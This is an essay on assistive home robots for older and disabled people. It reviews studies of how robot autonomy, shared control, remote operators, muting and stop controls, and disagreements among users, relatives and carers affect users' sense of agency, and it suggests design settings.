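A robot that asks permission for everything trains its user to say yes without listening, even when the question matters. It is better for the robot to ask only when the user would want a say.

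Such a point can be a single movement. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, Linda Sørensen and her colleagues describe a man with paralysis who took a glass from a robot. The handover went well, but he had been very unsure when the robot would let go. He wanted it to release the glass only when he said "ok", as a kind of agreement between them. The robot could have found, filled and carried the glass at level 8 and still waited for his consent before letting go.

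In an experiment that Olatunji and colleagues review, older people could complete practical tasks with a robot in either a low-autonomy or a high-autonomy mode, both of which kept a human involved. They generally preferred the mode that gave them an active part. The reviewers recommend autonomy that adapts to the user. That makes sense for someone whose abilities change from week to week, but a robot that increases its own autonomy without telling her could catch her unprepared. It should ask before it switches from acting only with her approval to acting unless she objects, and tell her how to switch it back.

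### Four robots in a survey

Yang and colleagues tested how the division of work affects people's sense of agency, and which division they prefer for different household tasks. They recruited 21 people at an American university, 18 women and three men, all aged 18 to 34. Most were keen on robots but had little experience of using them. After watching a 90-second video of the wheeled robot Stretch doing household tasks, the participants read descriptions of four versions of it:

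- A fully autonomous robot, which takes commands but can also start a job if it perceives the need.
- A user-programmed robot, which learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone. The user can take over with a controller.
- An operator-driven robot, which a professional controls remotely. The user schedules tasks, but the professional can log in whenever the robot is on.
- A user-controlled robot, whose every movement the user directs from a distance.

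For each robot, the participants rated on a five-point scale how much control, intention and free will they would have, how predictable the outcomes would be, how much the decisions would be their own, and how responsible they would feel. The researchers averaged the six ratings into a score for sense of agency.

They then fitted a statistical model to the scores. The model starts from 3.365 for a robot the user controls directly, then subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. For the fully autonomous robot, the third party is the manufacturer. If both subtractions apply, the model adds back 0.980 because the two losses overlap. It also adds 1.250 if the user trusts the third party. These figures give the following predictions.

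| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| Operator-driven, with a trusted operator | 3.365 − 1.996 + 1.250 | 2.6 |
| User-programmed | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Operator-driven | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

Control by a third party reduces the sense of agency more than twice as much as autonomy does. Whether the third party programs the robot or operates it by hand makes almost no difference, and the ratings for those two robots did not differ significantly.

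Yang and her colleagues conclude that user programming can preserve the sense of agency while the robot works alone. The comparison with the manufacturer's robot supports them, but a score of 2.5 is below the middle of the five-point scale, so it would be fairer to say that programming preserves some of the sense of agency. The advantage may not come from the programming alone, because participants may also have rated the robot higher for letting the user override it. The user-programmed robot was described as letting the user take over, while the fully autonomous robot was not and could start jobs unasked.

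In the second half of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for eight household scenarios. The researchers dropped two scenarios because participants had misunderstood them or made different assumptions. In general, people wanted to be more involved in tasks they thought were riskier, and more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

People mostly favoured the fully autonomous and user-programmed robots for watering plants and bringing in the mail, which they saw as low-risk. Over 90% of those who mentioned the low risk ranked one of these two first. Robots steered by the user or an operator most often ranked last. More than a third of participants worried about security or trust, for instance because an operator could see their parcels and perhaps their address.

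In the medium-risk scenarios, the robot fed the dog or played board games with an ill mother while the participant was away. People most often ranked the user-controlled robot first but disagreed about the next best. Some liked an outside operator, which one participant compared to hiring a pet sitter. Others thought a robot they had taught themselves would represent them better, and 43% ranked the user-programmed robot above the operator-driven one. That group included everyone who mentioned distrusting third parties, though only about a fifth of the small sample mentioned this.

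The high-risk scenarios were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the participant's own medication after surgery. A very large majority of participants ranked the user-controlled robot first, and the fully autonomous robot came last. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here."

These are first impressions from 21 young people who read descriptions and watched a video. None of them steered a robot, and some doubted that they could do it well. Some of their rankings might change if they had to steer one to the medicine cabinet while recovering from an operation. That was the only scenario in which the participant was the person in need of care. In the board game scenario, the mother is the user, but the survey measured her child's preferences, and she might feel differently about playing against a stranger. Yang and her colleagues call for work with disabled people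 and with real robots.

### Wanting to decide without having to steer

Chanseau and colleagues studied 50 participants aged 19 to 80 in a house in Hertfordshire. A wheeled robot called Sunflower helped each participant with four tasks twice, once making the decisions itself and once with the participant guiding it.

| Task | What the participant controlled in the guided version | Preferred the guided version | Preferred the autonomous version |
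|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a blood test | The appointment and the time of the reminder | 84% | 12% |
| Building a Lego figure | When the next instruction appeared | 78% | 20% |
| Dancing | The robot's steps, which copied theirs | 48% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits to the living room | Each turn, by calling "left", "right" or "stop" | 18% | 78% |

The remaining participants were undecided. One passage of the paper reverses the biscuit result, but the abstract, detailed results and participants' comments are consistent with the figures here.

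People felt more in control in the guided version of every task. In the biscuit task, most still preferred the more autonomous version, saying that steering was slow and that it was more comfortable not to micromanage the robot. In the blood test task, some felt "infantilised" when the robot chose the date for them.

How critical people rated a task did not predict which version they preferred, although the researchers had expected people to want more control over more critical tasks. Participants rated both the appointment and the biscuits as highly critical, yet made opposite choices about them. A person's general desire for control did not predict their preference either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a robot that could switch on a cleaning robot, the people who most liked to be in control wanted the more autonomous version.

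Chanseau and her colleagues conclude that for critical tasks people want to make the final decision when the task is mental, and want the robot to act on its own when the task is physical. Another explanation fits the results just as well. In terms of the ten levels, people may care about taking part in the planning and be happy to leave the acting to the robot, whatever the task. In the appointment task, the guided version let people make a decision about their own week, but in the biscuit task it only let them drive the robot. Nobody could choose where the biscuits went and leave the route to the robot. One participant who wanted to guide the robot explained that he would have liked the biscuits on another table.

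The experiment also made steering worse than it had to be. Sunflower could not recognise speech, so a hidden experimenter entered the commands, which caused delays, and the robot sometimes turned left first when it was meant to go right. The risks were also minor, such as a dropped biscuit, because the university's ethics committee did not allow anything dangerous. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would choose if a mistake could hurt them.

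### Nine disabled people and a robot called EVE

The Norwegian study by Sørensen and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot with nine potential users, aged 27 to 78, who all used wheelchairs full time. Eight had spinal cord injuries and one had muscular dystrophy, and they received between 3 and 168 hours of help a week. Eleven people had signed up, but one fell ill and another could not come because an assistant had called in sick.

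The participants met EVE, a humanoid robot on wheels, in a hospital flat where patients practise living independently. EVE first showed them five jobs, including picking up a towel and opening a bag of crisps. Each participant then asked it for a drink, which it served in a way that suited them. One man had a glass with a straw placed in a holder on his wheelchair, and a woman received a wineglass because she could hold it by the stem. Finally, the participants called a remote operator, who spoke through the robot and used it for a task each participant chose, such as scratching the back of one man's head with a stick.

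The first two parts looked automatic, but a person in the next room controlled EVE throughout. The researchers told the participants this at the end. About a week later, they interviewed the participants while showing them videos of their sessions.

The participants preferred automation for most tasks, but they did not want a robot to take over intimate care, such as help in the bathroom. They accepted a remote operator, and thought one necessary, for emergencies and for tasks the robot had not yet learned. None of them thought EVE was ready for use at home, but they were willing to test it there.

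This result is compatible with the American survey, in which full autonomy scored badly and came last for risky tasks, because the two studies involved different kinds of automation. The survey's autonomous robot could start a job unprompted and ran its manufacturer's program. EVE fetched a drink only when the participant asked, and the researchers had asked each person beforehand how to serve it. Its apparent autonomy was close to level 8, with the user setting the goal and some of the plan. In this respect it resembled the user-programmed robot, which the American students also liked for everyday chores.

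The two groups also had different alternatives. The American students could choose to control the robot themselves, and did so for the riskiest tasks. EVE's users could choose only between control by a machine and control by a stranger. Several had paralysed arms and hands, so steering a robot joint by joint might not have been an option for them. Their usual alternative was to wait for a helper.

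The Norwegian tasks also carried little risk, apart from giving drinks to people who could not hold a glass. For riskier tasks, such as those involving catheters and breathing masks, the participants wanted a human. The two groups therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

A more serious problem is that none of the participants in Norway experienced real automation. A trained operator made the robot's decisions, so EVE seldom went wrong, although it did drop something and sometimes froze. Most participants shrugged off its mistakes, but they might feel differently about a robot that made many more and did not notice them. The test shows that these nine people would like automation that works about as well as a skilled human operator, and the robots they could buy fall some way short of that.

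### Outside operators

An operator can take over when a task is beyond the robot, which is a large part of the appeal for companies whose humanoids cannot yet manage a home alone. The operator can work out which of two bottles the user means, finish a job the robot has abandoned, or look around after a fall. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, some people wanted a human in control because they thought the elderly mother would feel less lonely.

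Using an operator also brings back some of the awkwardness of having staff. Some American participants did not want to waste a professional's time on trivial tasks, just as some disabled Norwegians hesitate to ask an assistant to scratch an itch. A robot that passes every small task to an operator loses one of its main advantages over a human assistant, which is that users can ask for help without worrying about bothering someone.

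The greatest drawback is the loss of privacy. A camera that lets an operator find a dropped pill also shows the post on the table, the medicine labels and anyone who is undressed. *Preserving Sense of Agency* cites earlier research in which people preferred operators to see a filtered picture. Filtering works well for tasks like picking up a towel, but it may blur a medicine label that the operator needs to read, so the amount of detail should depend on the task.

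Even people in similar situations disagree on this. Seven of the nine people who met EVE were not worried about privacy. Sørensen and colleagues suggest they were used to having people in and out of their homes, and one compared the operators to an alarm company whose staff can look through its cameras. But two objected to anyone looking in without telling them. They wanted a log of every connection and a law against secret ones. One of them said that with an automatic robot, he would know he was alone at home.

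Most people in the earlier Norwegian focus groups had disliked the idea of outsiders watching through the robot, and seven of the nine people who met EVE had been in those groups. Meeting the robot may have reassured them, or the people who came to meet it may have been less worried to begin with. The operators also worked for 1X, EVE's manufacturer, and were careful how they behaved in front of researchers. A stranger logging in during everyday use might be less welcome.

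1X is now selling NEO, a successor to this arrangement that will rely heavily on remote workers at first. SMARTmania describes its safeguards, including booked sessions, closed-off rooms and lights that show when an operator is connected. These meet much of what the Norwegians asked for and are considerably better than those on the robot in the American survey, whose operator could log in at any time.

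A disabled owner in bed can't see the robot's lights when it is in the kitchen, so the robot should also announce aloud when an operator connects, as several Norwegians suggested. The bathroom is likely to be the first room she closes to operators, but she might also fall there, so she needs to decide in advance whether to let them in during an emergency.

Companies also have a financial reason to treat operators as temporary. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, NEO's monthly fee of $499 would pay for about 25 hours of one operator's time and leave nothing for the robot itself. Some of the Norwegians wondered how much such a service could relieve the shortage of carers if every robot needed its own operator. Someone who buys a robot for its remote help should therefore ask what will happen to that help, and to its price, once the company decides that the robot can work without an operator.

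The best outside operator is someone the user has chosen and can call when she needs help. In the American model, a third party lowers the score by 1.996 points, and trust in the operator adds back 1.250. The trust figure is rough because only some participants mentioned trust, but it is a reason to let users pick their operators.

### Settings for one household

The 79-year-old woman with the leased robot lives alone, speaks and hears well, and can walk, but has trouble bending down. The settings below suit her now. If her hearing got worse, for example, the fall alarm would need a flashing light or a vibrating wristband for her to reliably cancel it.

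| Job | Who does what | Level of robot autonomy | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding her to take medicine | She sets the times and the number of repeats. The robot checks the clock and the dispenser, and speaks. | Acts alone within her settings. It asks her if the dispenser and her account disagree. | She cannot be expected to ask for a reminder she has forgotten. An unnecessary one costs her a moment's annoyance, while a missed dose may matter. |
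| Suggesting exercise | The robot proposes a walk or a routine. She decides whether to do it and which one, and the robot then coaches her. | Action by consent, every time. | Skipping one session does little harm, and she knows better than the robot whether her knee hurts. If she says nothing, the robot should leave her alone. |
| Fetching dropped things | She names the object. The robot finds it, plans the route and brings it. | Level 8, with consent before it lets go of anything. It confirms the label before it brings medicine. | Steering would be tedious, and she can send back the wrong slippers. A broken glass or the wrong pills are harder to put right. |
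| Reporting a fall | The robot detects a possible fall and asks if she is all right. It calls her daughter if she does not answer within the time she has chosen. An operator may look through the camera only if she agreed to this beforehand. | Action by exception. | She may be unable to speak, so silence has to trigger the call. If she has only dropped a heavy book, she can cancel it, and her daughter hears nothing. |

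## Building controls that keep the user's sense of agency

Good settings do little for a user who has no practical way to use them. Researchers have studied controls most closely for robotic arms, which the user and the software may steer at the same time.

Help with steering is worth having because controlling a robotic hand by joystick alone is slow. A joystick usually moves in two or three directions, while the hand can move in three and also turn in three. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) quotes a man who could operate a robotic arm without automation. He estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The paper's own feeding robot took a minute and a half on average.

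### How a robotic arm guesses the goal and shares the steering

In shared control, the software guesses what the user is reaching for, plans its own path there, and mixes some of its steering with the user's. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) sets out these steps and their mathematics.

The simplest way to guess which object the user wants is to pick the one nearest the robot's hand, but this fails when the user reaches past a glass to get the bottle behind it. A better method also considers where the hand started. For each object, it compares the direct route from that starting point with the route through the hand's current position, and treats the object as unlikely if the detour is long. Dragan and Srinivasa tested both methods on recordings of people reaching for the farther of two objects, and the second method identified the right object for much more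 of the movement.

The software in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running probability that the user wants each object. It assumes that people usually push the joystick roughly towards what they want. Suppose a cup and a box of tissues start at 50% each, and the user gives a push that is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the tissues. The odds become three to one in favour of the cup, so its probability rises to 75%. A second push like it makes the odds nine to one, or 90%.

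The software then calculates the command it would give if it were steering alone, usually straight towards the likeliest object, and blends it with the user's:

movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the robot's, and α (alpha) is the robot's share of the steering, from 0 (the user steers alone) to 1 (the robot steers alone). Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident in its guess of the user's goal. One of Dragan and Srinivasa's measures of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the guessed object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is set to zero.

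In an invented example, D is 40 centimetres and α equals the confidence. The user pushes straight ahead at 4 centimetres per second. The software predicts that she wants the cup, which is ahead and to the right, so its command is 3 centimetres per second forward and 2 to the right. Both commands stay constant throughout the movement to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Distance to the cup | Robot's share (α) | Speed forward | Speed to the right | Angle between her push and the arm's movement |
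|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0 | 4 cm/s | 0 cm/s | 0° |
| 30 cm | 0.25 | 3.75 cm/s | 0.5 cm/s | 8° |
| 10 cm | 0.75 | 3.25 cm/s | 1.5 cm/s | 25° |

In the last row, the forward speed is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25, and the speed to the right is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

The arm has corrected her aim if she wants the cup, but if she wants the tissues straight ahead, it is pulling her off course, and she would have to push left at 6 centimetres per second to cancel the drift. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always find a command that gets the arm moving again, except in odd cases such as software that exactly cancels her every push. But the proof does not cover how hard she has to push, and a person with a weak hand may not be able to push hard enough.

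In one study, eight students made a robot grasp objects by moving their own arms. Sometimes the robot's help was cautious, and sometimes it was eager and took over once the software was fairly confident in its guess. Wrong guesses added 30 seconds to a task on average, and eager help made their effect worse. Eager help was more efficient overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. On easy tasks, some participants preferred cautious help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's eager movements and still felt in control, without noticing that they were no longer steering.

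*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) concluded that the right amount of help depends on the individual user as well as on the robot's confidence. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that blending the user's commands with the robot's is still common. One alternative treats the user's goal as uncertain throughout and helps without waiting to settle on one object. It improved performance, but users were not consistently happier with it than with blending, according to *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019).

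### More help, less sense of agency

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how blending affects the feeling of control. Twenty-four people, most aged 30 or under, steered a robotic arm towards a small can with a joystick. The joystick set the speed, and the software blended in its own direction at an α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants were not told the value. They then rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved as if it was obeying their will.

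As α rose, all four ratings fell and the arm's path, the study's measure of performance, became shorter. Across 120 ratings, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The researchers had fixed the goal in advance, so the software never had to guess it. Participants lost some sense of agency even though the help was aimed at the right object.

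The trade-off has exceptions. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still rated their sense of agency above the middle of the scale. Designers can therefore look for a level of help that gives most of the benefit while keeping the user's sense of agency at neutral or above.

In the second half of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn at any time. They grasped a water bottle or a golf ball balanced on a tee, in 192 trials. The dial started at 0.5, and the average setting was at or near that value in 54% of trials. It was near full automation in about 20% of trials and at zero in under 5%. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial during the movement. Collier and colleagues suspect that turning it while steering took too much attention, and they acknowledge that the starting point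 may have influenced people. Many users will probably keep the robot's factory setting, so that setting matters. It also makes sense to let users adjust the help before a movement rather than during it.

Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor the user's sense of agency by measuring the angle between her command and the arm's movement, as in the last column of the table above. In their data, low ratings of agency were associated with large angles. But the measure may be misleading for some of the people who most need the arm, because when a tremor pushes the joystick the wrong way, an arm that departs from the user's command may be doing what she wants.

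Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries either steered a robotic arm or let it work alone. Steering took much more effort, but on average people were more satisfied with it at the end.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, to eat fruit that a robotic arm offered them on a fork. In the low-autonomy mode, each person chose the piece of fruit, whether the fork should go in upright or tilted, how it should approach their mouth, and when. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of these decisions: how to pick up the fruit, when to offer it, or how to approach the mouth. Participants did not have to steer the arm in any mode.

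Participants said the low-autonomy mode took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but they showed no clear preference for the modes with more autonomy. Letting the robot take over a single step did not reduce the effort they reported. People with more severe impairments were keener on autonomy. The study included some planned robot errors. On average, participants said they would accept a failed pick-up about 30% of the time and a faulty approach to the mouth about 25% of the time. None noticed when the robot reacted five seconds late to an open mouth. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot and also showed no statistically significant preference.

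With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the modes are equally good. The researchers had also tuned the robot to succeed whichever option the user picked, so her choices could not make a bite fail.

Collier's software altered a movement while the person was making it, whereas the feeding robot's user made her choices between movements and the robot then carried them out. The second approach may be easier to accept, though neither study tests this. One man with a very high spinal cord injury wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except the speed. For someone like him, the useful controls are the choice of food and the speed of the arm.

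Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. According to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), relatively few robots of this kind have been used repeatedly at home, although many people have adopted wheelchair-mounted arms.

### Giving and confirming instructions

People who tell a machine to do something may not feel that they did it themselves. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two experiments in which people instructed a computer to act for them. Participants estimated time intervals, because people tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they feel they caused the effect. By this measure, participants felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. But when asked directly, they judged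 that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

If this holds for robots, a user who asks for the blue cup will feel more responsible for what the robot brings than one who asks for a drink. The robot can help by asking which drink the user means, or by repeating the order as it sets off. The evidence is indirect, since no robot took part.

Each question also takes effort to answer. In the low-autonomy feeding mode, the user made four choices per bite, so a meal of 30 bites would take 120. One participant disliked going "step by step". Another suggested that the robot should work alone and ask how to proceed only after a failure. A robot could also remember a user's answers, so that a fork angle she has picked ten times becomes the default until she changes it.

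The best way to give a robot instructions depends on the situation. Participants in the feeding study rated voice control higher than a screen when they ate alone, and the screen higher when they ate with a companion. One said the voice system interrupted the conversation, but another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking. Some participants pressed a button with their heads or used a device that responds to sips and puffs of breath. A robot should therefore accept instructions in at least two ways, and the user should be able to switch between them without help.

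### Announcing and explaining the next move

A robot can use speech, a screen, lights or its own movement to show what it is about to do. Speech reaches a user who is looking elsewhere and can include a reason, but it interrupts. A screen is quiet, but the user has to look at it. Movement needs no extra device, though a user may find it hard to tell where an arm is heading.

Liu and colleagues tried to make the robot's movement show which object it was aiming for. In a computer simulation, 20 participants steered towards one of two objects that were close together, and the program paused halfway. With ordinary shared control, participants thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials. When the robot took a route that pointed more clearly at the object it had guessed, this rose to 96%. With a real arm and 15 participants, clearer movement reduced the effort people put into steering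 by 27%, because they could see sooner that they could leave the rest to the robot. Reaching the object took about 11 seconds instead of 10.

In the simulation, some people found the most exaggerated version too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that clear, forceful movement could then make the mistake harder to ignore. But the user would also see the mistake sooner.

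*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) treats communicating the robot's intended movement as crucial for acceptance. People may still want different amounts of communication, and *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) includes how fast the robot moves and how much it talks among the preferences it sets for feeding and dressing. A sensible default is for the robot to say one short sentence before it moves and give reasons when asked. If the user asks why it came into the bedroom, it should name the instruction it was following and who gave it. Robots also need to explain their pauses. One man in the feeding study complained about the slow picking up and selecting, during which "there was a lot of thinking going on". Without some sign of why a robot has stopped, a user cannot tell whether it is working, waiting for her or broken.

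### Interrupting and muting

*A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) tested Guardian, a reminder system that used a tabletop robot with eyes on a screen, in homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Dutch participants also tried a character on a tablet. The 90 participants were older people receiving care, their relatives and professional carers, and trials lasted two to six weeks. The robot spoke reminders and suggestions, and the older person answered by tapping a tablet beside it, because the robot could not understand speech. In earlier tests, older people had been unable to mute it themselves, so the developers added a sleep mode.

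The older participants generally felt in control. They credited the option to mute the robot, its ease of use and its reliability in doing what it was programmed to do. One Italian participant said, "I am the one who decides when and what to report". Others did not feel in control because they could not work the tablet properly or enter their own appointments. Some in Switzerland had trouble holding the tablet and keeping it charged and online. The sleep mode was also in the tablet app, so anyone who could not use the tablet presumably had difficulty silencing the robot.

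These findings come from interview notes, and nobody tested a version without the sleep mode for comparison. Some of the Swiss participants discussed the system in a focus group but never lived with it. The study is still good evidence that a mute control matters to users, but it cannot show how much the control adds.

A robot can interrupt at a set time, after an event, or when the user seems free. Set times are predictable and easy to build, but they can be wrong. One woman in the Guardian study had to take her medicine at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, which the system could not know. She could have told it by pressing a "dinner is over" button, and the robot could then have counted the minutes. Waiting until the user seems free may be more polite, but it requires the robot to watch the user more closely.

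Guardian's sleep mode silenced the whole system, but a user might prefer to mute exercise suggestions for the afternoon and keep the medicine reminders. If she does silence everything, the robot should tell her when it will speak again and whether it will still respond to a fall. When it wakes, it can show her what she missed instead of reading all the old reminders aloud. If she leaves the robot muted for days, the designer should suspect that it interrupts too often or at the wrong times.

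### Pausing, stopping and undoing

A pause lets the robot resume where it left off, and a stop ends the job. Neither should always freeze the robot in place. An arm holding hot soup over someone's lap should first move away, while one pressing against the person should release the pressure at once. Emergency stops also have to meet safety standards.

In the feeding study, the arm stopped if the fork touched anything on its way to the face, and software kept the rest of the arm clear of the user's head. An operator also sat nearby, ready to stop it. A user at home has no such operator, so she needs a stop control she can operate in every position she uses the robot in. A button on the arm's base does not help someone who cannot lift her hand, and a spoken "stop" may fail while she is chewing. A head switch might work in both cases.

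Letting go of the joystick had opposite effects in the two recent arm studies. Collier's arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, whereas Liu's system took full control when the participant let go, so that it could finish the job. Collier's design is safer if the user faints or panics, but she has to keep using the joystick even when her hand is tired. Liu's design saves effort, but the arm would keep moving if she let go in alarm. She may also have other devices, such as a wheelchair, that stop when she lets go. A designer who chooses Liu's approach should add a separate stop control and make sure the user has practised with it.

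Undoing an action is harder for a robot than for a word processor. A robot that records where it found the slippers can put them back, but it cannot undo a spill. It can delay actions it cannot reverse, for example by holding a message to a relative for a minute so the user can cancel it. Without such safeguards, people may be afraid to try things. In Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang (2023), *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance*, one participant feared damaging something while learning, and another asked whether moving the robot in the wrong mode would break it.

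### Changing standing instructions

Carers set Guardian's reminders in their own app, although the researchers entered the first appointments after consulting them. The older person could mute the robot and change its voice, volume and speaking speed, but could not add appointments. Both older participants and carers objected to this restriction. Having relatives set reminders can save an older person from typing, but that person may then have to phone a relative to move a lunch reminder.

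A user can change the robot's behavior herself through end-user programming. *Preserving Sense of Agency* found that this kept some of the user's sense of agency even though the robot then worked alone. She can set a rule on a screen, such as when to bring a tray. She can also arrange blocks that each stand for an action, or give the instruction aloud. For physical jobs, she can move the robot's arm through the task by hand, which engineers call kinesthetic teaching. The robot then either records the whole movement or saves only certain positions, called waypoints, and works out how to travel between them.

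Ajaykumar and colleagues took a robotic arm on a wheeled table to the homes of 11 people aged 67 to 94 around Baltimore. Each session lasted up to two and a half hours. Participants chose tasks such as dusting a table, fetching a bag of groceries or loading a dish rack. To program a task, they pushed the arm by hand to a position, saved it as a waypoint on a laptop, worked the gripper with a button, and repeated the process. They could delete a waypoint saved by mistake. Afterwards they watched the robot carry out their program.

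The researchers traced 46 difficulties to poor design, 44 to changes that come with ageing, and 16 to unfamiliarity. Forgetting the sequence of steps was the most common problem, with 21 cases. Another 11 involved physically moving the arm, which was stiff enough to tire people. Two participants could not use the screen because of poor eyesight or inexperience with computers, so the researchers clicked for them. The oldest participant watched her husband do the programming. He saw a more basic problem with the method, which is that people who need a robot for a task because they cannot do it may also be unable to show the robot what to do.

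A different kind of control might avoid many of these difficulties. Participants suggested using a joystick, a laser pointer or a touchscreen, or drawing the path on a picture of the room. All the participants considered speech the most familiar option. Speech suits instructions like "dust the fan on Fridays", but it is a clumsy way to describe the exact angle at which a plate should enter a rack. A system could use speech to set the task and its timing, and let the user correct the movement by pointing.

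Programming the arm had benefits besides the finished program. Several participants enjoyed the mental exercise, and one would not have changed the method. Some learned what the arm could not do, such as folding sheets. Couples divided the work and caught each other's mistakes, and participants expected to ask their children for help. The study excluded people whose mobility problems would have kept them from moving the arm, and no participant reported a cognitive condition. Its results therefore probably underestimate the difficulty for many people who need physical help, and do not show how people with dementia would manage.

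Detailed control can have drawbacks for robots that provide company. The University of Chicago's *More Control, Less Connection* describes research on how customising a robot affects whether people see it as a social being. Related work has found that extensive control can make a robot seem less of a social being. This hardly matters for a robot that fetches objects. For a companion robot, the designer could keep the personality settings out of everyday conversation but easy for the user to find when she wants them.

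Users should be able to make most changes without programming. The 79-year-old woman with the leased robot may want her evening pill reminder after dinner instead of at six. She should be able to say so, hear the new rule repeated, and see it in a list that also shows who last changed each rule and when. If the new time does not suit her, she can restore the old one with a single command. If her daughter uses her phone in another town to change the reminder time, the robot should tell the woman before the change takes effect.

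## When several people give orders or the user's judgement is impaired

A list showing who last changed each of the robot's rules protects a user who can read it, understand it and object. A user in care may not be able to do all of this, and other people have claims on the robot too. Her daughter may pay for it, and a nurse may set its reminders. If she has dementia, she may forget by lunchtime what she agreed to at breakfast. The principle that "the user is the boss" gives little guidance when she and the people who look after her want different things, or when her own wishes change from hour to hour.

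### Louis, his falls and his poker

ACCOMPANY, a European research project on robot companions for older people, asked 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands about such disagreements. They met in 21 focus groups of older people (aged 62 to 95), paid carers, or relatives and friends who gave unpaid care. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, describe how the groups responded to four invented cases.

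In one example, Louis, who is 75, plays poker online through his robot. He falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and does not let the robot tell his family. After a recent fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, so his daughters-in-law had to spend more time caring for him. The family wants to reprogram the robot so that it reports his falls and blocks the poker.

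Paid carers usually thought the gambling was Louis's own business as long as he had the mental capacity to decide, and some suspected the relatives of protecting their inheritance. Older participants spoke up for the family, saying that his children would have to deal with the consequences if he ran up huge debts. Some felt that relatives who cook, clean and sit with him had earned a say about his falls. A Dutch carer thought the family could not force him, but could tell him that they would stop looking after him if he refused.

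Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests count, and that a fairly trivial interest such as online gambling should sometimes give way to them. But having a good reason to be heard is different from having control of the robot. Relatives who dislike Louis's online poker can argue with him or refuse to cover his debts, but if they can reprogram the robot, they no longer have to persuade him. He could also gamble on a phone, so blocking poker on the robot might achieve little except to make him dislike the robot. Jenkins and Draper warn that people who lose control of a robot may reject it altogether.

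Participants also distinguished between family members. Many thought that Louis's sons should decide, even though his daughters-in-law did as much of the caring. When the daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks to make him use a frame, most participants thought the women should have asked a doctor or nurse. A robot with one shared "family" account would hide disagreements among family members.

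Marie, 78, has leg ulcers. She likes the robot's reminders about antibiotics but ignores its prompts to raise her leg, and she misleads her nurse about how much she moves. Older people were the group most willing to let a robot pass such information to a nurse, although some called it unethical or "Big Brother-ish". A Dutch carer feared that someone could program the robot to turn against the carers. A British carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot inform on her. Marie could then explain, for example, that raising the leg hurts.

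Jenkins and Draper would let older people decide in advance what happens to information about them, and revisit the decision at intervals. They also see a dilemma in customisation, because a robot that people can adapt will suit more of them, but a domineering relative can adapt it too. The paper quotes selected remarks about fictional people and does not count opinions, so it is better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

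### Staff who want the last word

In a care home, staff usually hold the robot's password. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023), in *Situated Participatory Design*, worked with nine residents aged 77 to 94 at an American senior living facility. Each resident planned a job for a Stretch robot, which the researchers then operated from out of sight. Residents disagreed about how the robot should enter. One wanted it to knock and wait for an answer, while another wanted it to announce itself and come in. One resident gave up on newspaper delivery and instead asked for ice at exactly four o'clock for an afternoon cocktail.

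Three care workers then discussed the residents' plans. All three thought residents should be able to make requests, and wanted some supervision of the robot. They worried, for instance, that someone might ask for food that interacts with their medicine. One raised the ethical question of how to preserve people's dignity and choices while doing what is safest. Stegner and colleagues point out that ordinary care has not settled this question either.

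The cocktail example helps test how far supervision should go. Staff could ban ice deliveries for everybody because alcohol interacts with some drugs, or step in only for a resident who takes one of those drugs. The narrower rule requires a reason specific to that resident. Staff would find it hard to give such a reason for sending the robot through a closed door without waiting, unless it was responding to a fall. The evidence about what staff want is thin, since each care worker spoke for only about half an hour. The study also included only residents who could give their own consent, so it does not cover the people for whom supervision is hardest to get right.

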